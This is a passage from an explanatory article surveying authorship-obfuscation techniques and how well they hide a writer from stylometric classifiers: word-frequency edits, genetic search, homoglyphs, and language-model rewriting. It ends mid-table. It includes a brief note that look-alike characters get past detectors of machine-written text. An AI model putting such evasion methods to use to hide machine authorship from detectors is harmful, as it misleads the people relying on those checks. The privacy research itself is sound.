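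Workers who could see the original were able to repair such texts. The score for meaning rose to 4.12 and accuracy fell further, to 19%, although the accuracy figure covers only the 31 reviewers whose five reviews had all been repaired. Rewriting by hand without translation preserved meaning better and lowered accuracy more, so the nine translations mostly added work.

Asking strangers to rewrite a text means showing them the original. Almishari and colleagues consider this risk small for reviews, because someone trying to identify a reviewer would have to sign up as a worker, happen to get the right task, and later recognise the published version. They suggest that anonymous activists could use the same method. The danger is greater for Alice because her letter describes events at a particular company, and any worker who recognises the company could send Bob her original text.

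## Small edits chosen to mislead a classifier

Someone who disguises a text by hand, or pays a stranger to rewrite it, cannot tell which changes affect the analyst's conclusion. A program can test this by changing a few words, running an attribution classifier on the result, and keeping the changes that make the true author seem less likely.

Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original text, $x'$ an edited version and $a$ the true author. The program looks for

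$$\min_{x'} \; p_C(a \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x, x') \geq \tau$$

Here $p_C(a \mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier $C$ gives to the true author $a$, $M$ measures how much of the meaning survives, and $\tau$ is the lowest value of $M$ that the writer will accept. In practice, the program can stop as soon as another candidate author gets a higher probability than $a$.

Both quantities only approximate what Alice wants. She wants to mislead Bob's classifier, but the program only has $C$, which may be a different classifier. She also wants people to understand her letter, but $M$ usually just counts matching words.

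No program can try every possible version of a text. If 200 words of a 500-word letter each have five possible replacements, there are $6^{200}$ versions, a number with 156 digits. The methods differ mainly in how they choose which versions to try.

### Moving Madison's essays to Hamilton

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006) made an early attempt that dealt only with word frequencies. In *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, they worked out what James Madison would have had to change in the twelve disputed Federalist Papers to hide his part in them and lead an analyst to choose Alexander Hamilton instead.

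Kacmarcik and Gamon began with 14 papers known to be by Madison and 51 by Hamilton, and used decision trees to find the most revealing words. A decision tree sorts texts by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "upon" makes up more than 0.31% of the words. The first question uses the word that best separates the two authors, and its threshold shows how much the writer has to change that word's frequency. Kacmarcik and Gamon recorded the word, removed it from the data and built a new tree. They repeated this until the trees did no better than always answering "Hamilton", which is right for 78% of the known papers.

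Kacmarcik and Gamon first ranked 2,477 words. "Upon", a favourite of Hamilton's, came first, and "whilst" came second, with 12 uses in Madison's known papers and one in Hamilton's. But after they adjusted the ten highest-ranked words, half of the disputed papers were still attributed to Madison. They then restricted the ranking to the 35 words that Hamilton or Madison used more than once per 1,000 words. Adjusting the first 14 of these was enough to shift the attribution of all the disputed papers away from Madison. For paper 49, this meant adding six uses of "upon" and seven of "to", removing nine of "on", and making smaller changes to other words.

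To test the result, they trained five SVMs on lists of 3 to 70 words that earlier researchers had used to study the same papers. After the changes, all five attributed all twelve papers to Hamilton, though the SVM with the 30-word list had already attributed one of them, number 55, to him before any changes. Each paper needed between 42 and 91 changes, an average of 14.2 per 1,000 words. The SVM with three words was the easiest to mislead, and the one with 70 was the hardest.

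However, Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the numbers in the feature vector and never edited the essays. They could raise the count for "upon" by six without affecting any other count. Madison could change "depends on" to "depends upon" in an essay, which helps with two words at once, but adding seven uses of "to" would require new phrases, which would bring in other words. The figure of 14 changes is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the work involved.

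The edited vectors were also less effective against unmasking, a method by Koppel and Schler. The analyst trains a classifier to tell two sets of texts apart, removes the features it relied on most, and retrains it, repeating this several times. Accuracy falls quickly if one person wrote both sets, because only a few superficial features differ, and slowly if two people wrote them, because many other differences remain. When the edited papers were compared with Madison's known ones, accuracy still fell quickly enough to point to a single author, although less steeply than before. Adjusting all 35 words made the papers harder to recognise but required 25.1 changes per 1,000 words.

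### Advice for a human editor

Kacmarcik and Gamon thought a tool could be built to give writers this kind of feedback. McDonald and colleagues built one, Anonymouth, which works alongside an attribution program called JStylo. Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, explain that Anonymouth finds the features that set an author apart and suggests how to change them. If a text contains too many different words, for example, it may suggest replacing short words that occur only once with longer ones already in the text. In a user study, eight of the ten participants disguised their writing successfully with Anonymouth.

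A writer who makes every edit can keep the text readable and accurate. But a suggestion like the one above is hard to follow, because the writer has to find places where a particular long word fits. Later versions offered machine-translated alternatives for whole sentences, which the writer could adjust.

### The PAN programs

From 2016 to 2018, the PAN campaign ran a competition for programs that could do the editing automatically, and seven teams took part. Most of their programs applied fixed rules without using a classifier. Mansoorizadeh and colleagues replaced the author's most frequent words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary of related words. Keswani and colleagues used round-trip translation through German and French.

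Mihaylova, Karadzhov and colleagues used a program that moved each feature they measured towards its average in a collection of texts. In principle, an average text, like a translated one, doesn't point to any particular author. The program split the author's sentences if they were unusually long and joined them if they were short. It also added or removed function words, and corrected spelling mistakes or inserted common ones. According to *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019), it sometimes replaced a word with its dictionary definition.

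*A Girl Has A Name* (2020) describes a program by Castro and colleagues that simplified text. The program first counted contractions such as "don't" and their full forms. If contractions were more common, it expanded them all; otherwise, it contracted all the full forms. It then deleted some remarks in brackets and replaced words with synonyms not yet used in the text.

In Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues (2018), *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, the organisers tested all seven against 44 verification programs from earlier PAN competitions. They had previously averaged the share of each verifier's correct answers that a disguise reversed. This rewarded success against bad verifiers, since a verifier that got only two answers right would count as half defeated after one mistake. The new score was

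$$\text{score} = \sum_{d}\sum_{v} \big(c(v,d) - c(v,d')\big) \cdot I(v) \cdot U(d)$$

For each text $d$ and its disguised version $d'$, $c$ is 1 if the verifier $v$ correctly recognises the author and 0 if it doesn't. A disguise's score rises when a correct answer becomes wrong and falls when a wrong answer becomes correct. The weight $I(v)$ is larger for verifiers that are accurate and don't just make the same mistakes as others, and $U(d)$ is larger for texts that most verifiers get right.

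The program by Castro and colleagues scored highest, with about 43% of the points that a perfect disguise would have earned. One person also read three texts from each program and graded them for readability and meaning.

| Program | Readability (1 is best, 5 is worst) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kocher and Savoy | 1–2 | passable |
| Mansoorizadeh | 2 | correct or passable |
| Castro | 2–3 | incorrect |
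| Rahgouy | 3 | passable on average |
| Mihaylova | 4 | incorrect |
| Bakhteev and Khazov | 4 | incorrect |
| Keswani | 5 | incorrect |

Kocher and Savoy's twenty cautious rules, such as replacing "in fact" with "actually", produced the most readable texts but gave the least protection. Their texts lost marks for meaning mainly because the sentences were reordered, probably by a programming error. Rahgouy and colleagues' program left one text almost untouched and split nearly every sentence of another in the wrong place.

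These grades are rough because they rest on three texts and one reader. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), citing the previous year's evaluation, lists Castro's program among the few whose output was graded "passable" or even "correct" for meaning. Whichever grade is right, none of the seven hid the author reliably, and the verifiers did not allow for disguise.

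### One cycle of Mutant-X

Mahmood and colleagues use a classifier to guide the edits. Their program, Mutant-X, is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution. It makes random changes to a population of versions of the text and keeps the best. It requires no information about how the classifier works, only the probability the classifier gives to the true author for each version.

The population starts with only the original. If the classifier still attributes it to its author, Mutant-X makes five mutated copies, replacing 5% of the words in each. It picks the words at random but skips proper nouns. It finds replacements using word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. It chooses each replacement at random from up to five of the word's close neighbours, so "a smart message" might become "a wise letter".

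Ordinary embeddings place "bad" among the nearest neighbours of "good" because the two words occur in similar contexts. Mahmood and colleagues therefore reordered the neighbours by sentiment, which removes the opposite but doesn't guarantee a synonym. After reordering, the top five for "good" were "astonishing", "unbelievable", "respectable", "solid" and "commendable".

Mutant-X then applies crossover to some of the copies. It cuts two of them at the same random position and exchanges the text after the cut. The exchanged parts fit because each replacement swaps one word for one word, which keeps all the copies the same length. Crossover can combine useful changes near the beginning of one copy with useful changes near the end of another.

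Mutant-X then scores every version with the fitness function

$$F(x') = \frac{1}{\alpha\, p_C(a \mid x') + (1-\alpha)\,(1 - M(x, x'))}$$

$M$ is METEOR, a score from machine translation research. It matches the words of two texts, counting shared stems and synonyms as well as identical words, and lowers the score for differences in word order. Identical texts score close to 1. Mutant-X uses a weight, $\alpha$, instead of a strict threshold for meaning. Mahmood and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.75, so the classifier's confidence counts three times as much as meaning. Here is the calculation with invented values for four versions.

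| Version | Probability of true author | METEOR | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| First mutated copy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Second mutated copy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Product of crossover | 0.50 | 0.85 | 2.42 |

The second copy hides the author better than the first but scores lower because it has lost too much of the meaning. Mutant-X keeps the five fittest versions and mutates each of them, stopping when the classifier attributes the text to someone else or after 25 rounds. It repeats this search from the original up to 100 times and returns the successful version with the highest METEOR score. One passage can require about 60,000 mutated copies, so the method only works with a classifier that the user can query freely.

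### What Mutant-X achieved

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X on passages by five of the writers in Brennan and colleagues' 2012 collection. The classifier was a random forest, which took a vote among 50 decision trees and used the Writeprints-Static features. Mutant-X cut its accuracy from 87% to 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The three PAN programs in the comparison lowered it by between 7 and 30 percentage points. Mutant-X also scored higher on METEOR, at 0.54 compared with 0.36 to 0.45 for the others.

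The comparison gives Mutant-X an advantage. It had queried the same classifier that was then used to judge the results, whereas the PAN programs had no information about that classifier. METEOR was also part of Mutant-X's fitness function, so it had selected its versions partly for a high METEOR score.

Many of the example edits that Mahmood and colleagues gave are harmless, such as "babies" becoming "infants", but others do damage. "If this is a fact" became "If this is a hunch", a "reputation management toolbox" became a "reputation management wrench", and a group of women became "a organization of women". Each of these edits changes one word in a sentence, so the METEOR score barely falls even when the sentence's meaning changes.

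The disguise also shifted suspicion onto particular people. The classifier attributed 65% of the successfully disguised versions of one writer's texts to a single innocent candidate, along with 76% of another writer's. Mahmood and colleagues think this happened because the classifier already ranked that candidate second. If they are right, the colleague whose style is most similar to Alice's would be the most likely to be blamed.

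### When the analyst uses a different classifier

Mahmood and colleagues then gave the same disguised passages to other classifiers. The percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of 30 passages, so a change of three points represents one passage.

| Analyst's classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The random forest that Mutant-X consulted | 87% | 23% |
| SVM with the same features | 90% | 90% |
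| Random forest with other features | 77% | 63% |
| SVM with other features | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network with word embeddings | 73% | 77% |
| Same kind of random forest, different set of authors | 100% | 100% |
| Same kind of random forest, fewer authors | 100% | 100% |
| Vote among several classifiers | 93% | 90% |

The disguise had no effect on the SVM with the same features. An analyst who changed only the list of suspects and retrained the random forest recognised every author.

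An edit that misleads one classifier may not mislead another, because each divides the feature space between the candidates along its own boundary. Suppose two classifiers measure only how often a writer uses "but" and commas, as standardised rates $b$ and $k$. The first attributes a text to Anna whenever $2b + k$ is above zero, and the second whenever $b + 2k$ is. Anna's text has $b = 1$ and $k = 1$, so both attribute it to her. A program that checks its edits against only the first classifier might lower $b$ to −0.6 and stop, because $2b + k$ is now −0.2. But $b + 2k$ is 1.4, so the second classifier still attributes the text to Anna.

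Mutant-X also stops at the first version that crosses the boundary of the classifier it queries. Random forests may make this worse, because a decision tree checks whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so a tiny change can reverse its vote. An SVM combines all 557 features, so the same change hardly affects the total. The disguised passages differed from the originals mostly in the number of different words and the frequency of letter groups such as "ent" and "ing". The rates of articles, prepositions and punctuation barely changed.

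Kacmarcik and Gamon, by contrast, chose their changes with decision trees and found that the changes misled all five SVMs. They had changed the frequent words that most analysts of the Federalist Papers count, and the three shortest word lists all include "upon". There were also only two candidate authors, so making a paper look less like Madison's made it look more like Hamilton's. Edits to function words are hard to make, but they may transfer better because nearly every classifier uses those words.

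### Training against several classifiers at once

In *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) replaced the single classifier inside Mutant-X with an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote. They used ten SVMs, each trained on 30 features chosen at random from the Writeprints set. With so few features, each SVM is not very accurate alone, but their combined vote is. To mislead the ensemble, an edited text has to differ from the author's style in several ways at once. In the example with Anna, a program that had to mislead both classifiers would also have to reduce her commas.

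They also made Mutant-X run all its rounds, even after it had misled the ensemble, because a text that barely misleads one classifier may not mislead another. They then tested the disguised texts against other kinds of classifier and against JGAAP, an attribution program with its own features. The texts misled these systems 1.7 times as often as texts edited against a random forest, and 2.1 times as often as texts edited against a single SVM.

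Despite these ratios, an ensemble doesn't make a writer safe, because double a low success rate is still low. Most of the test classifiers also used the same Writeprints features as the ensemble, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an analyst who uses a style embedding. The program also had to change more of the text to mislead more analysts. The average METEOR score was 0.36 with the ensemble, compared with 0.42 and 0.40 with the single classifiers, which puts the ensemble's texts in the range of the PAN programs that Mutant-X had outperformed.

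### Searching without a classifier

A program can avoid depending on one classifier by measuring style directly. Bevendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation*, turned the optimisation round. They set a minimum for how far the text's style must move and searched for the version that reached it with the least damage to quality. Their measure of style was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two lists of frequencies. If $P$ and $Q$ are the lists for the author's known writing and for the edited text, and $R$ is the average of the two, the distance is

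$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{R_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{R_i}}$$

It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no features in common.

Each kind of edit carries a penalty based on how much it is likely to harm the text. A heuristic search keeps a list of partly edited versions and continues with the most promising one, judging by the penalties so far and an estimate of those still to come. Route planners work in much the same way. Unlike Mutant-X, this search doesn't depend on random changes turning out well.

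Bevendorff and colleagues report that the method defeated the best verification programs of the time, including unmasking, which had still identified Madison as the author in 2006. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* adds that such a method depends less on the quirks of any one classifier. But the writer has to choose which frequencies to compare, and an analyst may measure something else.

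ALISON, from 2024, targets longer patterns. It looks for revealing sequences of characters and parts of speech and rewords the phrases that contain them. Replacing single words mostly preserves sequences such as adverb, adjective, noun, which reflect how someone builds a sentence.

Language models now do much of this work because they can rewrite a whole sentence instead of replacing its words one at a time. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) lists synonym substitution among the early methods and notes that it often damaged grammar and coherence. Researchers still use Mutant-X to test other software. In *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025), for instance, researchers ran it on machine-written texts to see whether their classifier could still identify which language model had produced them.

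### Invisible and look-alike characters

Another kind of small edit changes the stored characters without changing how the text looks. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look the same, but a computer stores them as different numbers. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. Other characters have no width and serve purposes such as controlling the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. If a writer puts a zero-width character inside "the", a person still reads "the", but a program that counts function words finds an unknown word or two fragments.

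TraceTarnish, the disguise whose separate parts Dilworth tested in *Occluded Oculus*, relies heavily on such characters. In two earlier studies from 2026, Dilworth examined how many words need them. In *StegoStylo*, Dilworth (2026) took the sentence "Privacy for the weak and transparency for the powerful" and put an invisible character into one word, then two, and so on up to all nine. A verification method in the *stylo* package then scored each version from 0 to 1 for how well it matched a candidate author. Changing up to 22% of the words had little effect, changing 33% was enough to hide the author, and at 77% and above the score was 0.

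In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) repeated the test with look-alike letters in an eight-word version of the sentence. This time the threshold was 37.5%, and going beyond 50% brought little improvement. It made no difference whether the look-alikes replaced vowels or consonants.

Dilworth concludes from this that at least a third of a text's words need to be changed, and calculates that a 101-word text would need about 38 changes. But the thresholds of 33% and 37.5% each represent three changed words, in nine- and eight-word versions of essentially the same sentence. "For" and "the" occur twice each in that sentence, so changing one "the" halves its count. In a text where "the" occurs fifty times, one change would lower the count by 2%. Nine words are also too few for any stylometric method to reveal much.

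The *StegoStylo* study also included a longer sample by Eric Hughes, one of three writers on privacy and cryptography whom Dilworth used as candidates. After the full TraceTarnish treatment, Hughes ranked as the least likely author of the three. However, the attribution method had also failed on the untreated sample, giving John Gilmore 0.84 and Hughes only 0.51, so an analyst relying on it would be easy to mislead.

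*Occluded Oculus* gives better evidence because it used fifteen disguised versions of a whole essay, Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. Dilworth made them with every possible combination of translation, paraphrasing, rewriting by a language model and the special characters. The classifier attributed all eight versions with special characters to Timothy May and all seven without them to Hughes.

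The disguised text did not closely resemble May's writing. With special characters alone, its distance to the nearest text by May was 2.67, compared with 2.76 for Gilmore and 2.79 for Hughes. The version that had only been translated was 0.43 from Hughes's original. The characters had moved the essay far from all three writers, and May was nearest by a small margin. The classifier had to pick one of the three, but an analyst who could answer "none of these" would see that something was wrong with the file.

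### Cleaning up the characters first

None of these tests included an analyst who normalised the characters (converted them back to ordinary ones) before counting anything. To do this, a program deletes the zero-width characters and then replaces each look-alike with the Latin letter it resembles, using a table such as the Unicode organisation's list of confusable characters. The standard normalisation built into most programming languages isn't enough for the second step, because it treats Cyrillic letters as distinct from the Latin letters they resemble.

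With a complete table, this removes the special characters and restores the original wording letter for letter. Synonyms and paraphrases, by contrast, destroy some of the evidence of how the author wrote. The TraceTarnish version that uses only special characters would then differ from Hughes's manifesto only in some British spellings.

Dilworth gives reasons why cleaning may work less well in practice. One is that Cooper and colleagues found no tool that converted every possible look-alike, and had to correct some by hand. That would slow an analyst down, but a few missed characters would hardly keep the author disguised. Another reason is that cleaning can remove special characters that are part of the author's style. This matters little for a letter written in English, since few people type Cyrillic vowels in the middle of English words, and an analyst can convert those vowels without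 changing the punctuation.

Researchers have also tested look-alike letters against software that detects machine-written text. In studies that Dilworth reviews, Macko and colleagues found that the letters got past detectors at least half of the time, but were easy to find and repair by cleaning the text first. Dugan and colleagues found that the letters reduced the performance of most detectors by 40.6% on average, but that of GPTZero, a commercial detector, by only 0.3%.

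The characters also make the disguise obvious to anyone who searches for them. Dilworth answers that if everyone used the same tool, their texts would all look alike, much as users of the Tor network hide among one another. That doesn't help Alice if she is the only one of a hundred employees who uses the tool. The characters can also make a text hard to follow with a screen reader, and a website may delete them when Alice posts her letter.

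Dilworth's main defence is that TraceTarnish has several layers, so the translation, paraphrasing and rewriting remain even if an analyst removes the characters. But the classifier identified Hughes as the author of every version that had only those layers. Its training data included the undisguised manifesto, which made this easier than it would be for Bob, who has no clean copy of Alice's letter to compare.

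## Rewriting whole texts with neural networks and language models

A neural network can rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single words. It converts the original into lists of numbers, then produces the new version one word at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of every word in its vocabulary, given the original and the words already written. This can change syntax, punctuation and function words together.

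Training such a network is the hard part. Translation programs learn from millions of sentences paired with their translations, but nobody has a large collection of texts that people wrote twice, once naturally and once in disguise. Researchers have therefore needed another way to score a rewrite, and the methods differ mainly in what they use to score it.

### Training a rewriter to mislead an analyst

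Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, used a classifier. Their main experiment was about age: one network rewrote teenagers' blog posts in the style of adults, and a second did the reverse. (They trained others for gender and for the speeches of two presidents.)

The input is a single sentence. One half of the network condenses it into a list of numbers, and the other half produces a new sentence from that list. A classifier then estimates the probability that an adult wrote the result. The two take turns at training. The classifier learns to separate real adult sentences from rewritten ones, and the rewriter learns to raise the classifier's estimate. If $s$ is the teenager's sentence and $s'$ the new one, training the rewriter reduces

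$$L = -w_1 \log p(\text{adult} \mid s') - w_2 \log P(s \mid s') - w_3 \log M(s')$$

where the weights $w$ set the importance of each term. The first term is small when the classifier takes the sentence for an adult's. With that term alone, the network could turn every post into the same typically adult sentence. The second term prevents this by running the reverse rewriter on $s'$ and calculating how probable it is to get $s$ back, which should be high if the content is still there. In the third, $M$ is the probability that a language model of adult blogs gives to $s'$, which is low for broken grammar.

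On whole blogs, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.32, below the 0.54 expected from random guessing. F1 combines how many members of a group the classifier finds with how often it is right about them. The rewritten posts scored 0.69 on METEOR, the measure of shared wording that Mutant-X also uses. Another version, which compared meanings with a ready-made sentence embedding, lowered F1 to 0.08 but also lowered METEOR to 0.40.

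Shetty and colleagues count any classifier score below chance as a success, but a score close to chance protects the writer better. There are only two age groups, so an analyst who suspected that the program had been used could reverse the answers of a classifier that was nearly always wrong.

A4NT's disguise worked fairly well against classifiers that had played no part in its training. Ten other neural classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.85 on the original blogs and 0.53 on the rewritten ones, though the best still reached 0.62 on the rewritten blogs. The disguise may have transferred better than Mutant-X's because A4NT learned from the writing of a whole group, whereas Mutant-X changed a text only until it fooled one classifier. However, all ten classifiers had learned from the same collection of blogs, and none used hand-picked stylometric features.

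The network changed the meaning most when the subject of a text revealed who wrote it. It replaced "wife" in an adult's text with "crush", because wives are a typical subject for adults and crushes for teenagers. It also changed "I do believe all you need is love" to "i dont think all you need is love". When it rewrote Barack Obama's speeches in the style of Donald Trump, the classifier's F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but METEOR was only 0.29. It changed one sentence about a situation getting worse into one about the media getting worse.

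Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, replaced the two-group classifier with the style embedding LUAR. The rewriter no longer needs a target group, since it only has to move away from the original. They also started from language models that could already write English. For each Reddit comment, the model generates several rewrites, and each receives a reward:

$$R = 3 \log d + 2 \log m + \log f + \log g$$

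Here $d$ is the LUAR distance between the rewrite and the original, $m$ is their similarity in meaning according to a sentence embedding, $f$ is fluency, and $g$ is whether the rewrite is as grammatical as the original. A rewrite that repeats any run of three words, or is much shorter or longer than the original, counts as a failure regardless of its other scores. Reinforcement learning then makes rewrites with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

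The weights matter a great deal. Here are three rewrites of one comment, with invented scores and equal fluency and grammar.

| Rewrite | Style distance | Similarity in meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.10 | 0.99 | −6.93 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.90 | −2.29 |
| Free | 0.80 | 0.40 | −2.50 |

The average reward is −3.91, so training encourages the balanced rewrite, but also the free one, which has lost much of the meaning. The cautious rewrite scores lowest because the logarithm of its tiny style distance is a large negative number.

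Bao and Carpuat trained Keep it Private on 7.12 million comments by 30,000 people. They report that its rewrites misled several analysts in a test with 68,000 candidate authors, and that human readers rated the quality highly. A later comparison by Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, was less favourable. It used posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. Given one original post, LUAR placed the right account among its eight best matches 45.6% of the time. Rewriting with Keep it Private reduced this to 17.6%, still above the 3.2% expected from guessing. The rewrites scored 65 out of 100 for preserving meaning, and some contained broken words such as "griev ing" and "in sensitive".

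### Generating many versions and filtering them

*JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) needs no training against an analyst. It uses GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on the writer's own computer. The model is too weak to paraphrase well by itself, so JAMDEC generates many versions of each sentence and discards the bad ones.

It first picks keywords, partly by looking for words that a language model finds hard to predict. In "An ex holding a grudge can do a lot of damage", "grudge" is harder to predict than "of" and says more about the content. GPT2-XL then writes new sentences that continue from the preceding text and have to include the keywords. It builds up to fifty candidates side by side, one word at a time, and ranks each unfinished sentence $y$ by

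$$\text{score}(y) = P(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 D(y, Y) + \lambda_2 C(y)$$

where $P$ is its probability after the preceding words $x$, $D$ is how much it differs from the candidates $Y$ already chosen, and $C$ is how well it covers the keywords. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance variety against content.

Two more models filter the candidate sentences. One estimates whether the new sentence follows from the old one, and the other checks the grammar. If no candidate passes, the original sentence stays, or a simple rule-based program alters it.

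On texts by ten of the writers from the 2012 collection, JAMDEC reduced the accuracy of a group of classifiers with Writeprints features by 44%, compared with 19% for round-trip translation. But a neural network fine-tuned for attribution was slightly more accurate on the disguised texts than on the originals. With only 49 texts, these results are imprecise, but the two attribution methods differed so much that the protection clearly depended on which one was used.

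Fisher and colleagues rank the methods by an average of three scores: the drop in accuracy, preservation of meaning, and grammar. This average overrates disguises that hide little. An unaltered text would score 0 for the drop in accuracy and 1 for meaning, so if its grammar scored 0.85, its average would be (0 + 1 + 0.85) / 3, or about 0.62. That is higher than the 0.57 JAMDEC scored in the test with three writers.

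The filters also let invented material through. The sentence about the ex became a long one about someone "short sighted" who would do anything for revenge, however much it hurt the other person. Round-trip translation did no better, producing "An old man who holds a knife". Such an invention might be acceptable in a restaurant review, but in Alice's letter it could become a false accusation.

Unlike Keep it Private and JAMDEC, *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) looks for what is unusual about a particular writer. The researchers chose seven features of style: length, function words, reading level, formality, sarcasm, active or passive voice, and type of writing, such as narrative or persuasive. They had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 1,500 paragraphs in sixteen ways, for example more formally or with fewer function words. They used each set of rewrites to train an adapter, a small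 set of extra weights that shifts a larger language model's writing in that one way.

To disguise a text, the program scores the writer on all seven features, compares the scores with the average of other writers, and selects the features that stand out most. The strength of each adapter depends on how unusual the writer is on that feature. If Alice were 2.4 standard deviations more formal than average, the program would apply the "less formal" adapter with a weight of 1.2. The weight would be 0.7 if she were within one standard deviation of the average, and 1.5 if she were more than three away. She can also set the features and weights herself, and because the adapters are applied one after another, she can see what each has changed.

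The table compares StyleRemix with other methods on speeches by three presidents, on blogs, and on essays from the 2012 collection. The drop is the percentage of the classifier's original accuracy that the disguise removed.

| Method | Speeches: drop | Speeches: meaning | Blogs: drop | Blogs: meaning | Essays: drop | Essays: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleRemix, adapters merged | 41.2 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 9.2 | 75.3 |
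| JAMDEC | 29.2 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 45.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, told to rewrite | 16.8 | 80.2 | 18.9 | 77.8 | 2.5 | 84.0 |
| Round-trip translation | 10.3 | 89.1 | 9.4 | 83.7 | 1.5 | 92.8 |

Methods that hid the writer better generally kept less of the meaning. StyleRemix offers the best compromise, although the researchers picked the number of adapters that worked best for each kind of text and ran JAMDEC with its default settings. The drop of 41.2% is relative to the classifiers' original average accuracy of 94%, so an analyst would still name the right president about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Almost nothing worked on the essays, probably because the rewriting kept each participant's topics.

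### Rewriting towards a group of similar writers

As language models improved, researchers could also try disguises that needed no special training. In *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), Alperin, Leekha and colleagues tested obfuscation and the impersonation of a specific person as attacks on authorship verification. Successful impersonation, like Anna's edits in the worked example, makes someone else the suspect. Ma and colleagues reported that paraphrasing and imitation by language models both made verification less reliable.

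Imitating the style of a group spreads suspicion over more people. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for students' course forum posts. Education researchers want to share such posts, but privacy rules often forbid it, even with the names removed. A standard paraphrase would spoil the data by removing confusion and informality, which are part of what the researchers study. The rewritten posts therefore have to keep the style of students in general while hiding that of the individual writer.

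The method first separates a post's content from its style. One language model condenses the post into bullet points. Another turns the post into a template by replacing the academic content with labels such as "concept or knowledge" and keeping the surrounding words. The method also clusters all the posts by their style embeddings. One cluster on the university forum consists of short, polite requests for help, and another of replies that begin with a greeting and praise and end with exactly two numbered questions.

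The program takes the twenty posts in the original post's cluster that are closest to it in style and divides them into five sets. A language model then writes five versions of the post from the same bullet points and template, imitating the style of a different set each time. All of a student's posts go in the same set, so they can influence at most one version. The program averages the style embeddings of the five versions, adds a little random noise, and releases the version closest to the result.

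To measure the remaining risk, Li and colleagues assume that the analyst has other posts by every student and ranks all the students as possible authors. If the right student comes first, the post scores 1; if second, 1/2; if tenth, 1/10. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank. They divide it by the value that random ranking would give:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{mean reciprocal rank}}{\text{mean reciprocal rank by chance}}$$

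A ratio of 1 means the analyst does no better than chance. With 6,231 students, the chance value is about 0.0015, so a ratio of 70 corresponds to a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.105. An analyst would get that score by ranking the right student first for roughly one post in ten and far down the list for the rest. Because the chance value shrinks as the list grows, ratios from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

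| Posts | Candidates | Analyst's method | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University forum | 6,231 | LUAR | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| | | Wegmann style embedding | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| | | Stylometric features | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Stanford online courses | 10,626 | LUAR | 200.1 | 87.6 |
| | | Wegmann style embedding | 88.1 | 35.7 |
| | | Stylometric features | 15.3 | 11.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 5,702 | LUAR | 123.5 | 55.4 |
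| | | Wegmann style embedding | 22.9 | 9.5 |
| | | Stylometric features | 31.4 | 12.4 |

Rewriting roughly halved the risk from LUAR, the strongest analyst, but the remaining risk was 35 times chance, which is still far from anonymity. The stylometric analyst's ratio on the university forum hardly changed, and by less than the variation between repeated runs.

The sample posts that make the rewrites sound like students also bring back some of the individual writer's style, as one would expect, since they were the posts closest in style to the student's own. When Li and colleagues gave the model only the bullet points and the template, LUAR's ratio on the university forum fell to 22.2, and DP-Prompt, a paraphrasing method from research on differential privacy, did slightly better. These versions kept the meaning about as well but sounded much less like the originals.

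In a survey, 24 students compared pairs of rewrites and chose the one that sounded more like the original author. They chose the cluster method's rewrite in 67% to 71% of judgments. This is a success for Li and colleagues, who want to preserve style for research, but Alice would want the opposite result.

### Why one good rewrite is not enough

All these methods disguise one text at a time, but a blogger or forum user publishes many under one name. Each disguised text may contain only a faint trace of its author, and an analyst can combine the traces from many texts.

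Odds make the sum easy. Suppose Bob has 100 equally likely suspects, so that the odds on Alice are 1 to 99 before he reads anything. After rewriting, each text still carries evidence of 0.5 in log-odds, which means that its features are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable if Alice wrote it as if someone else did. If the texts are independent pieces of evidence, then after $n$ of them

$$\log \text{odds} = \log\frac{1}{99} + 0.5\,n = -4.60 + 0.5\,n$$

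One text brings the log-odds to −4.10, a probability of 1.6%, which is too low for anyone to accuse Alice. But ten texts bring the log-odds to 0.40, a probability of 60%.

| Texts | Evidence of 0.5 per text | Evidence of 0.25 per text |
|---|---|---|
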